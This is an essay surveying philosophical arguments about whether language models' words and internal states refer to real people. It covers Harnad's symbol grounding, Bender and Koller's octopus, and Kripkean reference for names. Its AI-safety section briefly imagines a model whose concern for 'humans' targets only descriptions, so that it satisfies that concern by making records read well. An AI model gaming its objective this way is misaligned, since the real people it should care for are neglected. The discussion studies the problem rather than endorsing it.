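# Whether a language model's concept of a person refers to real people or only to patterns of words

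## What it would mean for a model's word "human" to refer to people

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous body of text how to continue a piece of writing. When a person uses the word "human", it normally refers to living people with bodies. The model learns the word only from text, most of it written by people and much of it about them. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree over whether that is enough for the word in the model's output, or anything going on inside the model, to refer to people, or whether all of it only reflects how people use words.

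A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and many layers of arithmetic then adjust each vector based on the others. "Bank" therefore ends up with different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. The model uses the adjusted vectors to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, a model given "To be or not to" might put the highest probability on "be".

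In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words in total. After each round, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. Later, in preference tuning, people rank the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they preferred and less likely to give the kinds they ranked low. At every stage, the model has internal states, which are patterns of activity that affect its output.

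### Form and reference

Form is the observable side of language. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), an influential statement of the sceptical case, counts marks on a page, bytes in a file and the movements of a speaker's mouth or a signer's hands as form. Reference is the relation between a word or an internal state and the particular thing or kind of thing it is about, which is called its referent. The word "Paris" has five letters, and its referent is a city. A general word has no single referent like this, but it has an extension, which is everything the word is true of. If "human" in a model's output means what it means in ordinary English, its extension includes all embodied people, that is, living human beings with bodies, whether or not anyone has written about them.

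The same string of words can refer to someone in one case and to nobody in another. Ants crossing a patch of sand might leave a track in the shape of an English sentence about a mathematician, and a friend might send the same sentence by text message. The friend's message is about the mathematician even if it is false, while the track is about nobody, though a passer-by may find meaning in it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) adapt this contrast from the philosopher Hilary Putnam in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* and ask whether a model's output is more like the message or the track.

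The track lacks referential grounding, a connection to a referent that does not depend on a reader's interpretation. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) introduced the term because "grounding" had come to mean too many things. Some researchers use "grounding" for a link between a word and a sensory image, others for links among words, common ground between people in conversation, or a link to a database. Each of these connects one representation to another, but doesn't explain how any of them connects to the world.

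To say that a system has referential grounding is to claim fairly little about it. A map of Paris is about Paris but doesn't understand geography. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a model with grounded states understands language or has a mind, and in a later post about the paper they say they don't claim it is conscious either. Understanding may well require reference and much more. A sceptic about machine consciousness can therefore accept that a model's "human" refers to people, and someone who thinks models are conscious would still have to show that the word refers to them.

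### Words and internal states

Two questions about reference often get run together. One concerns the words a model outputs, and the other concerns its internal states.

A written word can refer although nothing in the device that printed it refers to anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine a page that comes loose from a biography of Shakespeare and blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, which starts making copies by accident. The name on the copies still refers to the poet, because it stands in the right causal connection to what the biographer wrote. The photocopier has no beliefs or intentions, and no state of its toner is about Shakespeare. (Whether the device or its user refers, in the sense in which a speaker refers to somebody, is a further matter. Mandelkern and Linzen set it aside for models, and so do Lederman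 and Mahowald at the outset.)

Unlike a photocopier, a language model produces mostly new text, but the photocopier example still shows that a system's words can refer to people even if its internal states do not. Butlin (2021), in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, argued that language models cannot understand human languages because they perform only linguistic tasks. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reports that Butlin has since modified his position but still thinks that pre-training on next-token prediction is not the kind of history that plausibly gives internal states content about the world. Butlin nonetheless holds that the outputs are meaningful, because using a word meaningfully depends on a linguistic system that already exists, and the model's outputs can draw on that system whatever its internal states are like. Coelho Mollo and Millière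 instead start from the internal states, reasoning that if the states that produce a sentence have content, the sentence gets its meaning from them.

Researchers can also look for patterns in a model's internal states that match something outside the model. In Meta's Llama-2 models, they have found patterns that match spatial and temporal structure. Such a match is suggestive, but, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions, it isn't enough to establish reference, since models can share a geometry without being sensitive to the same property of their input.

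### Four things "human" might be about

Suppose that a chatbot, asked for a line of hospital dialogue, outputs this sentence:

> The nurse told the doctor that she was tired, and that nurses are human too.

"The nurse" may have no referent, as in a short story. But "human" is a general word, so it could be true of many things even if this nurse is made up. There are four candidates for what those things are.

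1. Embodied people. "Human" is true of the living women and men who work on wards and whose legs ache at the end of a shift, including those about whom nobody has written a line.
2. The writers of the training text. "Human" is about whoever produces writing of a certain kind, and a tired human is one whose messages get shorter and worse spelled towards morning.
3. Characters and descriptions in that text. "Human" covers the nurses of novels, hospital dramas, obituaries and staffing reports. A real nurse comes in only through her textual trace, meaning what she wrote and what others wrote about her, and an invented nurse may count for just as much.
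4. Patterns of word use alone. "Human" is about nothing. It has a place among other words, near "person" and "people" and at some distance from "spreadsheet".

Each of these is worth taking seriously. The case for the writers is that predicting text depends most on modeling them accurately. Mandelkern and Linzen think it plausible that models increasingly learn to model what a writer means to communicate, because this helps predict the next word. A model could become very good at this while treating a human only as a source of sentences.

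One advantage of textual traces as a candidate is that they are what the model actually receives. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes training as converting "linguistic traces" of human dealings with the world into stable numerical relations. On his account, the model's words might refer to the world derivatively, through these traces, and he does not conclude that they refer to the traces themselves. A historian similarly learns about a medieval village through tax rolls, and that knowledge is still about the village. The worry behind the third candidate is that nothing connects the model's words to anything beyond the traces.

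The fourth candidate is patterns of word use. The distributional hypothesis, an old idea in linguistics, holds that the contexts in which a word appears can represent its meaning. Word vectors work on roughly that principle, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Grindrod retells a well-known finding that the step from "man" to "woman" had about the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen", though nothing in the training text labelled any word as masculine or feminine. Word patterns can therefore carry more information than one would guess, and they might even amount to meaning. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that meaning arises from the relations among a system's internal states, and that models probably capture important aspects of it. On that view, "human" can have a meaning, such that being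 a nurse implies being human and being human implies getting tired, while the question of what the word refers to stays open. If the fourth candidate is right, "human" can have a meaning in the model but does not refer to anybody.

A model of any of the four kinds could output the sentence about the nurse. All four would also give the same answers to most follow-up questions, because what people write about humans overlaps heavily with what is true of them. Fluent talk about people is therefore weak evidence about which candidate is right.

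### The Chinese-Chinese dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) is the classic statement of why words alone might never refer to things in the world. It addresses the theory that the mind is a symbol system, a device that combines arbitrary tokens by rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. An observer can interpret the tokens as standing for things, but Harnad asked how they could stand for things without relying on an observer's interpretation. John Searle had asked a slightly different question in his earlier Chinese Room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. As Grindrod points out, Searle was asking whether a computer could understand, while Harnad was asking what it takes for a system to be in a meaningful state.

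Harnad's illustration has two versions. In the easier one, someone has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry defines unfamiliar characters with other unfamiliar characters, so looking up a word leads only to more characters the learner doesn't understand. This is difficult but perhaps possible, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar. Harnad attributes their success to their knowledge of a first language and their experience of the world. In the harder version, the learner has no language and must learn Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary, which Harnad thinks is impossible.

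A dictionary may define "human" as "person" and "person" as "human being", which is a very short circle. These definitions can help a reader who is already familiar with people, but for a reader who isn't, they only link one meaningless symbol to another.

Unlike a dictionary, a training corpus contains arguments, diaries, complaints about night shifts and instructions for lifting a patient. The "king" and "queen" result also shows that statistical analysis can extract features that are nowhere explicit in the text. Grindrod gives this point considerable weight against the quick argument that a model given only text can yield only text. But he notes that a sceptic can still reply that this may only capture relations between words. A model might learn that "x is a queen" rules out "x is a king" and still have nothing that relates "queen" to the set of actual queens. Coelho Mollo and Millière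 grant that vectors are less arbitrary than the symbols Harnad had in mind, because patterns of use shape them, but find that his problem still arises for vectors. They call this the vector grounding problem.

Harnad proposed connecting words to sensory input. A system that could tell horses from donkeys by what its sensors detected would have something besides more symbols to attach "horse" to, and more complicated words could then be built from simple ones like it. Many people have a similar first thought about chatbots, which is to give them a camera. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this links a word to a sensory representation, and we can still ask what makes that representation about horses. If they are right, giving a model a million photographs of nurses would not settle whether its word "human" is about the people in them or about patterns in pixels.

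### Why AI safety needs an answer

Developers tune chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, and harmlessness requires someone who could be harmed. Some people in AI safety hope that a model trained on so much writing about people will have learned something that works like concern for them, as well as the vocabulary. That concern would have to depend on a concept that refers to real people.

Imagine that some internal state steers a model away from whatever would be bad for "humans". If the state is about embodied people, the nurse on the night shift is covered, and so is her patient who has never written anything down. If it is about characters and descriptions, a system could satisfy it by seeing to it that the records read well. The internal state matters more here than the printed word, because the state is what shapes what the system does. A word can refer to people by courtesy of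 the community that uses it, photocopier-fashion, and guide nothing. (Reference would not be sufficient, of course: a system could have an accurate concept of humans and want something else.)

The four candidates may not be the only possibilities. In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's internal states might track features of the world that don't match human concepts, because its training is so unlike a person's upbringing. A state that researchers label "human" could correspond to human beings in most cases but not in some that no one has thought to check.

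Anyone who claims that a model's "human" refers has to explain what fixes the reference, and whether a reference fixed in that way picks out embodied people. Proposals for what fixes it include the history of the word, the intentions of a speaker, the training that selected an internal state, and a match between the structure inside the model and the structure of the world. An account that works for the name of one famous man may not work for a general word that applies mostly to people who are not famous and have left little or no trace in text.

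An account of reference has to leave room for mistakes. Millière and Buckner use a frog to explain why. Suppose that flies, and occasionally bees, cause a state in the frog's brain. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about flies-or-bees, and the frog never makes a mistake. Now suppose a model classifies a post about night shifts as written by a human, when another chatbot wrote it. The model is wrong if "human" refers to embodied people, but right if it refers to anything that writes that way.

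## The octopus that learns from messages alone

Bender and Koller, two computational linguists, imagined a learner that overhears a long conversation between real people, whereas Harnad's learner had only a dictionary. Their paper won best theme paper at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and researchers still disagree about its conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether models understand language.

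In the story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands. They send each other messages using telegraphs left by earlier visitors and connected by a cable along the sea floor. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, finds the cable and taps it. O knows no English and cannot visit or see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. It listens for a long time and learns to predict how B will answer whatever A sends. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

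O, the octopus posing as B, can manage small talk. In Bender's lecture slides, A remarks on a pretty sunset and O replies that it is like a lava lamp, which is a good enough answer. Then A builds a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions and asks what B thinks. O can reply that it's a cool idea, because B has responded to other news that way. But O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't tell A what might go wrong. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to defend herself. Bender and Koller think O has nothing useful to offer, and that A will eventually realize that O isn't B.

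### The argument in steps

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which someone can use the expression *e* to convey the intent *i*. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and it concerns something outside language, such as a catapult or a bear. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it. The expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses, helps with this. "There's a bear outside" has one conventional meaning, but a speaker can use it to ask for help or to point out something nice to look at.

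Laid out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, and these intents concern things outside language.
2. To learn a relation between two kinds of thing, a learner needs evidence about both.
3. A system trained only on form gets expressions, and no evidence about the intents behind them.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.
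5. A system that has not learned meaning will fail some sufficiently sensitive test.

The fifth step predicts that O will give itself away in some new situation. But the argument also claims that "coconut" in O's messages, or whatever state produces the word, does not refer to coconuts. Even complete success in conversation would not refute this claim, just as the ants' track from the previous section would still be about nobody if it happened to spell out excellent advice. Poor advice from O would also be weak evidence for the claim, since people often give bad advice about things they can refer to.

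Michael (2020) argues in *To Dissect an Octopus* that the octopus test is meant to illustrate what is missing from O's input, not to evaluate actual systems. He also distinguishes it from Searle's Chinese Room. Searle held that a machine might behave perfectly and still not think, whereas Bender and Koller hold that a learner needs something that text doesn't contain.

### The bear in 2020 and now

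Bender and Koller tried the bear example on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its replies in Bender's slides include "The bear is chasing me!" and "You're not going to get away with this!" They also gave it simple sums, which it got wrong or didn't answer. They wrote that arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

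Michael thought this comparison was unfair. O practises answering as B and then has to answer as B, but GPT-2 practised continuing web pages, and a page that opens with someone fleeing a bear could easily be a story. A model might have the knowledge needed for good advice and still produce something else, because it wasn't trained to give good advice.

The blogger Gwern Branwen soon ran several of the prompts through GPT-3, the next model in the series. It got the sums right, and it gave reasonable advice about the bear after he reworded the prompt. In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) counts arithmetic as a failed prediction, because researchers have since trained even small models to add. Today's chatbots handle all of these requests without special wording. They can suggest changes to a catapult design, and they usually tell someone facing a bear to back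 away slowly and not run.

This settles the matter for arithmetic, but less clearly for the broader prediction. The web has plenty of advice about bears, so a model can give it by something close to recall, while O has heard only two people chatting. Current chatbots also learn from more than text. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, point out that preference tuning adds a signal about successful communication that raw text doesn't contain. The prediction is also hard to refute with a list of successes because, as Michael notes, it requires only that there be some test a text-only system would fail.

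### About the islanders, or about their messages

Most of the discussion has been about coconuts and bears, but O is better placed to refer to people. A or B causes every message that O intercepts, while a coconut affects only the occasional message that mentions it.

Suppose A sends short, careless messages when she is tired, and B responds by telling her to get some sleep. To predict B's replies, O develops a state that becomes active when A's messages are short and careless. This state could be about A's tiredness or about the messages. Her tiredness causes the messages, and the messages cause the state, so the state carries information about both. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) finds the octopus argument strongest on the assumption that only causal or informational links can ground content about the world. But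 O's state has such links to both A's tiredness and her messages, so the links alone don't determine which of the two it is about.

The two readings differ on what counts as a mistake. One evening A is wide awake but has hurt her hand, so her messages are short. O's state is wrong if it is about tiredness but right if it is about short messages. O's training doesn't help decide between the readings, because O learns only from what B sends next, and B can't see A either. B thinks she is tired and tells her to go to bed, as O predicted.

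B can think about A, and be wrong about her, even if they have never met and B receives only her messages. So the fact that O receives only A's messages doesn't by itself show that O's states can't be about her. Unlike O, B has experience of other people, including of being tired and of seeing others tired. The sceptic therefore needs to explain why someone must have met some people before they can think about a particular person they haven't met.

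Guerzhoy compares O to astronomers, who saw lights moving in the sky without knowing why and worked out theories of the bodies behind them. Kepler did this largely from observations that Tycho Brahe had collected. Many theories fit any set of observations, and Guerzhoy suggests that O, like an astronomer, could prefer the simplest. The simplest theory of the messages on the cable might well include two lasting sources, each with its own moods and habits. But astronomers already knew about moving bodies and were trying to explain the lights, whereas O is trying to predict messages. We would have to examine O's internal states to find out whether it develops one for A herself along the way.

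Even if O had a state that was about A, this would not give it a concept of humans. Its concept might be of whatever sends messages, which corresponds to the writers of the training text, one of the four candidates for what "human" is about. That concept would include O itself, an octopus, once it cuts the cable and starts replying, and would exclude a third castaway who never uses the telegraph.

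Rhee argues that the sceptical conclusion about the words O sends would be right if form were just random signs, which ordinary language is not. If O had tapped a cable carrying random pulses, predicting them well would not have connected it to anyone. But the messages O intercepts come from A and B, and on theories that trace reference through causal chains of use, O might pick up the use of A's name from them. This better supports the claim that O's words refer to A than the claim that its internal states do, since a photocopied name can also refer to someone, though the photocopier has no concept of that person.

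### Can meaning do without reference?

Piantadosi and Hill accept that O lacks something, such as knowledge of what a coconut looks like, but deny that this makes its words meaningless. People understand "justice", which has no obvious referent, and "aphid-sized accordion", which has none. They can reason that a King of San Francisco would live in the Presidio, though no such king exists. "Postage stamp" has referents, but no one has considered all the possible ones, which might include stamps made of clear glass or, for intelligent ants, of pheromones. Roughly, something is a stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered.

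Philosophers call this relational view of meaning conceptual role theory. Piantadosi and Hill think a language model can learn the relations between concepts from text because people's concepts produced the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity causes that movement. They also cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and often places the parts of a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data contained no zinc ions.

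Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume reference is the key to meaning and never show it. This objection fits what Bender and Koller say about coconuts better than it fits their definition of meaning, which concerns communicative intents. A could intend to tell B about an aphid-sized accordion whether or not one exists. Piantadosi and Hill reply separately to the point about intentions, arguing that a model converts internal states into language, so its output expresses whatever conceptual roles those states have.

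Piantadosi and Hill may well be right about meaning in general. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that a model's representations lack meaning if meaning is only reference (unless something brings reference in indirectly), but may have it if meaning includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, the way a word presents its referent. Piantadosi and Hill call reference "just one (optional) aspect" of a concept's role, relevant to some concepts and not others. But reference is certainly relevant to "human" if the concept is supposed to support concern for actual people, so their account of meaning in general doesn't settle the question about people.

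They also say that the right relations between concepts let one determine the referent. O might know that an islander has a body, gets tired and is afraid of bears. This fits A, but it also fits the heroine of a novel about two castaways, so something other than the conceptual role has to make O's state about A. The gravity analogy doesn't explain what does, because on their account people's concepts directly produced the text. By that reasoning a model can learn how people think about people, but it remains an open question whether the model's own states are then about people.

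### How much contact would be enough

Michael questions the premise that a learner needs evidence about both sides of a relation. His example is a hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence of observations as the product of hidden states. An algorithm can sometimes recover those states from the observations alone. It then takes only a little extra information to say which recovered state is which. (The algorithm starts with a strong assumption about what kind of process it is looking for, as Michael acknowledges.)

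Michael extends the octopus story to show what this would mean for words. Underwater, O works out where every colour word belongs on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of these look like. It then surfaces, and A shows it what light, warm and saturated colours are. O can now use "lavender" correctly, although no one has shown it anything lavender. Michael concludes that O must have learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. Bender said something similar in an online discussion of the paper, granting that a "toe hold" combined with the structure of language could in principle let a learner work out a great deal. The toehold may not need to be large if *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) is right that word vectors map precisely onto vectors from vision models.

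The same extension works for people. Suppose O surfaces on A's island, meets the castaway who has never used the telegraph, takes her for A, and asks her about the catapult. O seems to have made a mistake, because it has applied what it learned about A to somebody else. But this is a mistake only if what O learned underwater was already about A. If O's states began to refer only once it surfaced, they would have become about the woman it met.

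This is some reason to think that O could refer to A before meeting anyone. Even if O thought of her only as "whoever sent those messages", as a sceptic might reply, it would still be thinking about A, although it would have to distinguish the sender from what she sends. The test is less helpful for the general word "human". If O takes a seal on the beach for a human, it is wrong by the standards of English, but the story doesn't show that O is wrong by any standard of its own.

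Michael also gives a reason to doubt that text-only training would provide such a standard. A model's stored claims might be true facts, but they might equally be common beliefs, or what encyclopedias report or American schools teach. These categories largely overlap, and he sees no reason to believe that a model gives the true claims a special status. The same reasoning applies to the difference between what is true of people and what others usually write about them.

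### What a perfect learner could get from text

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) replaced the octopus with a mathematical problem. It began with another of Bender and Koller's examples, in which a model learns from computer code but never sees a program run. Critics had pointed out that code contains assertions, lines in which a programmer states that two expressions have the same value. These are usually true, so the text itself contains clues about what the code does. English has rough equivalents, such as "this cat is the cat that Mary owns".

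In the formal version, every expression has a value in a context, and the context is just the text on either side of it. The learner can query an oracle to find out whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner must give each expression a representation after finitely many queries. A second program, with no access to the oracle, must then determine from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any context where both are valid.

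This is possible if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Arithmetic without variables is an example. The learner checks possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one that equals the target expression, then records the position of that first match. "2+6" and "8" have the same first match, so they get the same number.

Learning meaning from text alone can become impossible when an expression's value depends on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of programming languages that differ only in a secret number *m*, which may be infinite. Each program in these languages contains a number *n* and a function that checks whether *n* is less than *m*. The learner has to represent this function and the word "True" so that a separate program can tell when they are equal.

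If *m* is infinite, they are always equal, and the oracle confirms this each time. The learner has to stop asking at some point, so suppose the largest *n* it has tried is 1,000. If *m* had been 1,001, it would have received the same answers and produced the same representations. But when *n* is 1,001, the function gives "True" in the language where *m* is infinite and "False" in the other, so the same representations can't be right for both.

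The proof requires the learner to answer correctly for every number in an unlimited range. Merrill and colleagues note that if *n* has a known maximum, the learner can quickly search for the point where the answers change. Their model also leaves out the world beyond the text, so the referent of "the dog" could depend only on the surrounding words. They don't claim to prove anything about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder to learn than code. In a follow-up experiment, *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), models trained only on expressions from a strongly transparent logic learned to compare and evaluate them consistently, but had difficulty when the researchers removed the transparency.

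The positive result is more informative about the islanders' case than the impossibility proof is. A successful learner identifies which expressions have the same value and represents that value by a position in a list. It might learn that A's phrases "my sister" and "the woman who taught me to swim" always have the same value. It would then have a number for A's sister, but the theorem holds whether or not that number is about her. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning consists of identifying objects in the real world, a system without grounding cannot, in a direct sense, understand it. They asked instead whether such a system could reproduce the relations between meanings.

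Cheng and Cotterell also study what speakers intend. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, so a line such as "have chewing gum?" doesn't state who has it. They tried to recover the intended pronoun from the internal states of six models, using 904,996 short lines from Chinese television subtitles, about a fifth of which omitted the pronoun. A simple rule, which copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85% of the time. None of the models did much better, and the calculated ceiling on accuracy was about 93%.

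The ceiling comes from splitting up the uncertainty about a speaker's meaning:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning M given the utterance U. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty that remains even when the context C is also known, and the second is the uncertainty that knowing the context would remove. A better representation of the utterance can't reduce either term, however much text the model has learned from.

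A person who had only the subtitle would face the same limit. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as context, and O has been listening to that for a long time, so it might fill in the missing "you" or "she" as reliably as B does. But they treat being able to recover a meaning as necessary for representing it, not sufficient, so even a perfect score would leave open whether O was thinking of A or had only found the right pronoun.

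## A person's name passed from writers to a model

If the octopus can pick up A's name from the messages it intercepts, a model might similarly pick up names from its training text. A name is an easier case than "human" because it normally stands for one particular person. Philosophers also have a well-developed theory of how people can use the name of someone they have never met and know almost nothing about. Saul Kripke gave it in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) as an alternative to the view that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions people associate with it.

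### Descriptions and chains

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch explains the descriptive view, which holds that competent users of a name associate a description with it, and that the name refers to the one thing that fits the description, or fits it best. For "Barack Obama", the description might include having been president of the United States. Kripke attributed the view to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, though scholars dispute whether Frege held it. In John Searle's looser version, the description is a bundle of properties, and the referent needs only most of them, or the most important ones.

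But people often know too little about someone to single them out, or have their facts wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a logic student called Luke, the friend whose text message they contrast with the ants' track. Everything Luke knows about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano comes from one sentence in a bad article, which credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If "Peano" in Luke's message referred to whoever fits Luke's description, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. But Luke has obviously said something false about Peano.

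In Kripke's account, someone is first given a name, which then passes from speaker to speaker. Parents name their baby, or the police name an unknown killer, whom they identify by what the killer did. The parents talk about the child to friends, the friends talk to other people, and each new user intends the name to refer to the same person as it did for whoever they learned it from. Kripke's example is the physicist Richard Feynman. Someone might hear of Feynman in a marketplace, learn only that he is a famous physicist, and be unable to tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann. They can still refer to Feynman, even if they forget where they heard the name.

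A name can pass from one person to another without keeping its reference. Suppose someone hears about Napoleon and gives his name to a pet aardvark. The aardvark's name is causally connected to the emperor, but the owner isn't talking about the emperor when calling the aardvark. Kripke therefore requires the receiver of a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from.

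A defender of descriptions can propose a more modest one, such as "the person his contemporaries called Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen answer with a variation on a case of Kripke's, in which both Peano and Gödel went by "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes and got their present names only later. Luke would still be talking about Peano. This reply works well against the description about Peano's contemporaries, but less well against "the person people now call Peano", which Luke also believes is true of Peano and which fits the right man. Koch accepts that Kripke's argument doesn't conclusively refute the descriptive view.

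### "Peano" in a model's output

Suppose that a model trains on the same sentence Luke read and outputs "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Mandelkern and Linzen answer the sceptic's objection about form by pointing out that Luke, too, received only a string of letters. He refers to Peano because whoever wrote the article took the name from earlier uses, which go back to Peano himself. This history fixes the referent even though Luke couldn't trace it and has a false belief about the person it leads back to. The model's training text, unlike the ants' track, has the same history.

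Mandelkern and Linzen's last example is a man called Izzy, who is shut in a sensory deprivation chamber at birth. His only outside contact is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He somehow learns to use it and eventually sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the usual mistake about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to accept that Izzy has joined the speech community and is referring to Peano. That seems right, and it's a serious problem for anyone who thinks that reference requires contact with the referent. But Izzy has a human brain and presumably wants to get out. Someone who thinks that a chain of reference runs through people's intentions can accept that Izzy refers to Peano and still deny that a model's words refer.

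Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's "Peano" refers to Peano depends on whether its use of the name connects to him through the right kind of chain. They take the model's ordinary-looking use of language as some evidence that it does. They don't claim to have settled the matter, and they leave open whether a model can have even a minimal intention to follow its community's usage. If they are right, the name refers to a man born in Piedmont in 1858, not to the articles about him, even though the model received only articles.

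Koch tries to explain how a model could inherit a name's reference, assuming that models have no mental states and therefore no intentions. He argues that Kripke's requirement serves to keep a new user's use of a name continuous with earlier uses, which rules out cases like naming a pet aardvark "Napoleon". People usually achieve this continuity by intending, when they first pick up a name, to use it as others do. After that, they mostly use the name automatically, so Koch thinks it is enough that they don't form a contrary intention. A model therefore needs something to secure continuity when it acquires the name. Koch thinks pre-training does this, because it builds the model to use words as its training texts do. He adds that this need not be true of every language model, since developers could train one to deviate.

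The phrase "use words in the way the texts use them" is ambiguous. Pre-training makes a model more likely to put "Napoleon" where a writer would have put it, whereas Koch needs the model to use the name for the same person the writer meant. These usually go together, but the training text also uses "Napoleon" for a pig in *Animal Farm*, a town in Ohio and a kind of cake. A model that matches all of these uses is continuing several chains of reference at once. Mandelkern and Linzen grant in the preprint of their paper that the variety of the training data might make a model's reference very indeterminate, though they think the same is true of people on a smaller scale.

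If a user tells a chatbot that Napoleon is an aardvark, its next reply will be about the aardvark. Koch allows that a chatbot can take over a name and its referent from a user's message, although most chatbots would keep them only for that chat. The chatbot's use of "Napoleon" then continues the user's chain of reference rather than the historians'.

### Whether history can do the work alone

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argues against what he calls naïve externalism, the view that the history of a name or kind word grounds its reference without anyone's intentions playing a role. He acknowledges that Mandelkern and Linzen don't explicitly endorse this view, but thinks their optimism about reference in language models depends on it. He also denies that Kripke held it, since for Kripke speakers' intentions connect each use of a name to earlier ones.

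Ostertag's argument starts from the idea that to explain why one thing is the case rather than another, we need to cite something that makes the difference. His example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in about one case in ten. If John has paresis but José and Maryan don't, then John's untreated syphilis explains the difference, because the other two never had it. It wouldn't explain why John has paresis and another untreated patient doesn't.

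Ostertag applies this to "water". Mandelkern and Linzen had borrowed Hilary Putnam's story of a planet where the lakes and rivers contain a liquid that seems like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. The word's history can explain why our word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, since nobody here has come across XYZ, but not why it refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Everyone who has drunk, spilled or named water was also dealing with oxygen, so both are equally part of that history.

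Ostertag doubts that an appeal to experts can repair naïve externalism. The proposed repair is that other people defer to chemists about what water is, and chemists reserve the word for pure samples of H2O. But chemists also ask for a glass of water at lunch, and even in the laboratory, what they count as water depends on whether they are heating a bath or studying isotopes. An ordinary speaker would have to defer to exactly the right uses, which seems to require the beliefs and abilities that naïve externalism was supposed to do without.

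The same difficulty arises for people's names. Today's uses of "Peano" trace back to Peano, but also to his parents' choice of name and, for nearly everyone now, to books and articles. Causal history alone therefore doesn't explain why the name refers to the man rather than to the written record of him. Kripke can explain this by saying that Peano's parents meant the baby and that later speakers meant to keep whatever referent the name already had.

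Mandelkern and Linzen can probably say something similar, because they describe a model's inputs as forms with histories "of referential use". If what people meant by a name is part of its history, then those people settled whether it refers to the man or the record long before anyone built a language model. The remaining question is whether the name still refers when a model uses it. Ostertag agrees that a model's outputs could in principle refer if models can have the relevant intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to other users, but he doubts that either condition holds.

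This objection is weaker against Koch, because he adds a mechanism to the history. Whether the mechanism is enough depends on the same ambiguity about what it means to use "Peano" as the writers did. If that includes using the name for the man they had in mind, then the model refers to him too. If it means only producing the name in similar contexts, Koch still has to show that the model's use of the name refers to Peano.

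### If people refer and words don't

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy reject an assumption that the other three share. They are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in people's minds, and they think words don't refer at all. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, they hold that people refer, by using words. Luke can refer to Peano, but the letters on his friend's phone can't. Those letters and the ants' track give a reader exactly the same data. The difference is that the friend assumes a person wrote the letters and meant something by them, though for all the friend knows, a virus on the phone produced the message.

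Baggio and Murphy ask what we should conclude about a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell English sentences, which might be as fluent and accurate as a model trained on Wikipedia. They think it fairly obvious whether this would have any philosophical significance, and presumably they mean that it wouldn't. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, and can also explain why the two models differ, since only Wikipedia's "Peano" has a history of use by people. Baggio and Murphy see no such difference, because neither model has the mental structures that a person uses to refer.

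They also doubt that the pieces of text a model processes can have a history of use. The software that prepares text for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and people have never passed "lessness" from one to another as a word. It could split an unusual surname in the same way. But this objection seems to rule out Luke's referring to Peano too, since the article reached him as letters. The name "Peano" has a history that leads back to Peano even though the letter "P" does not.

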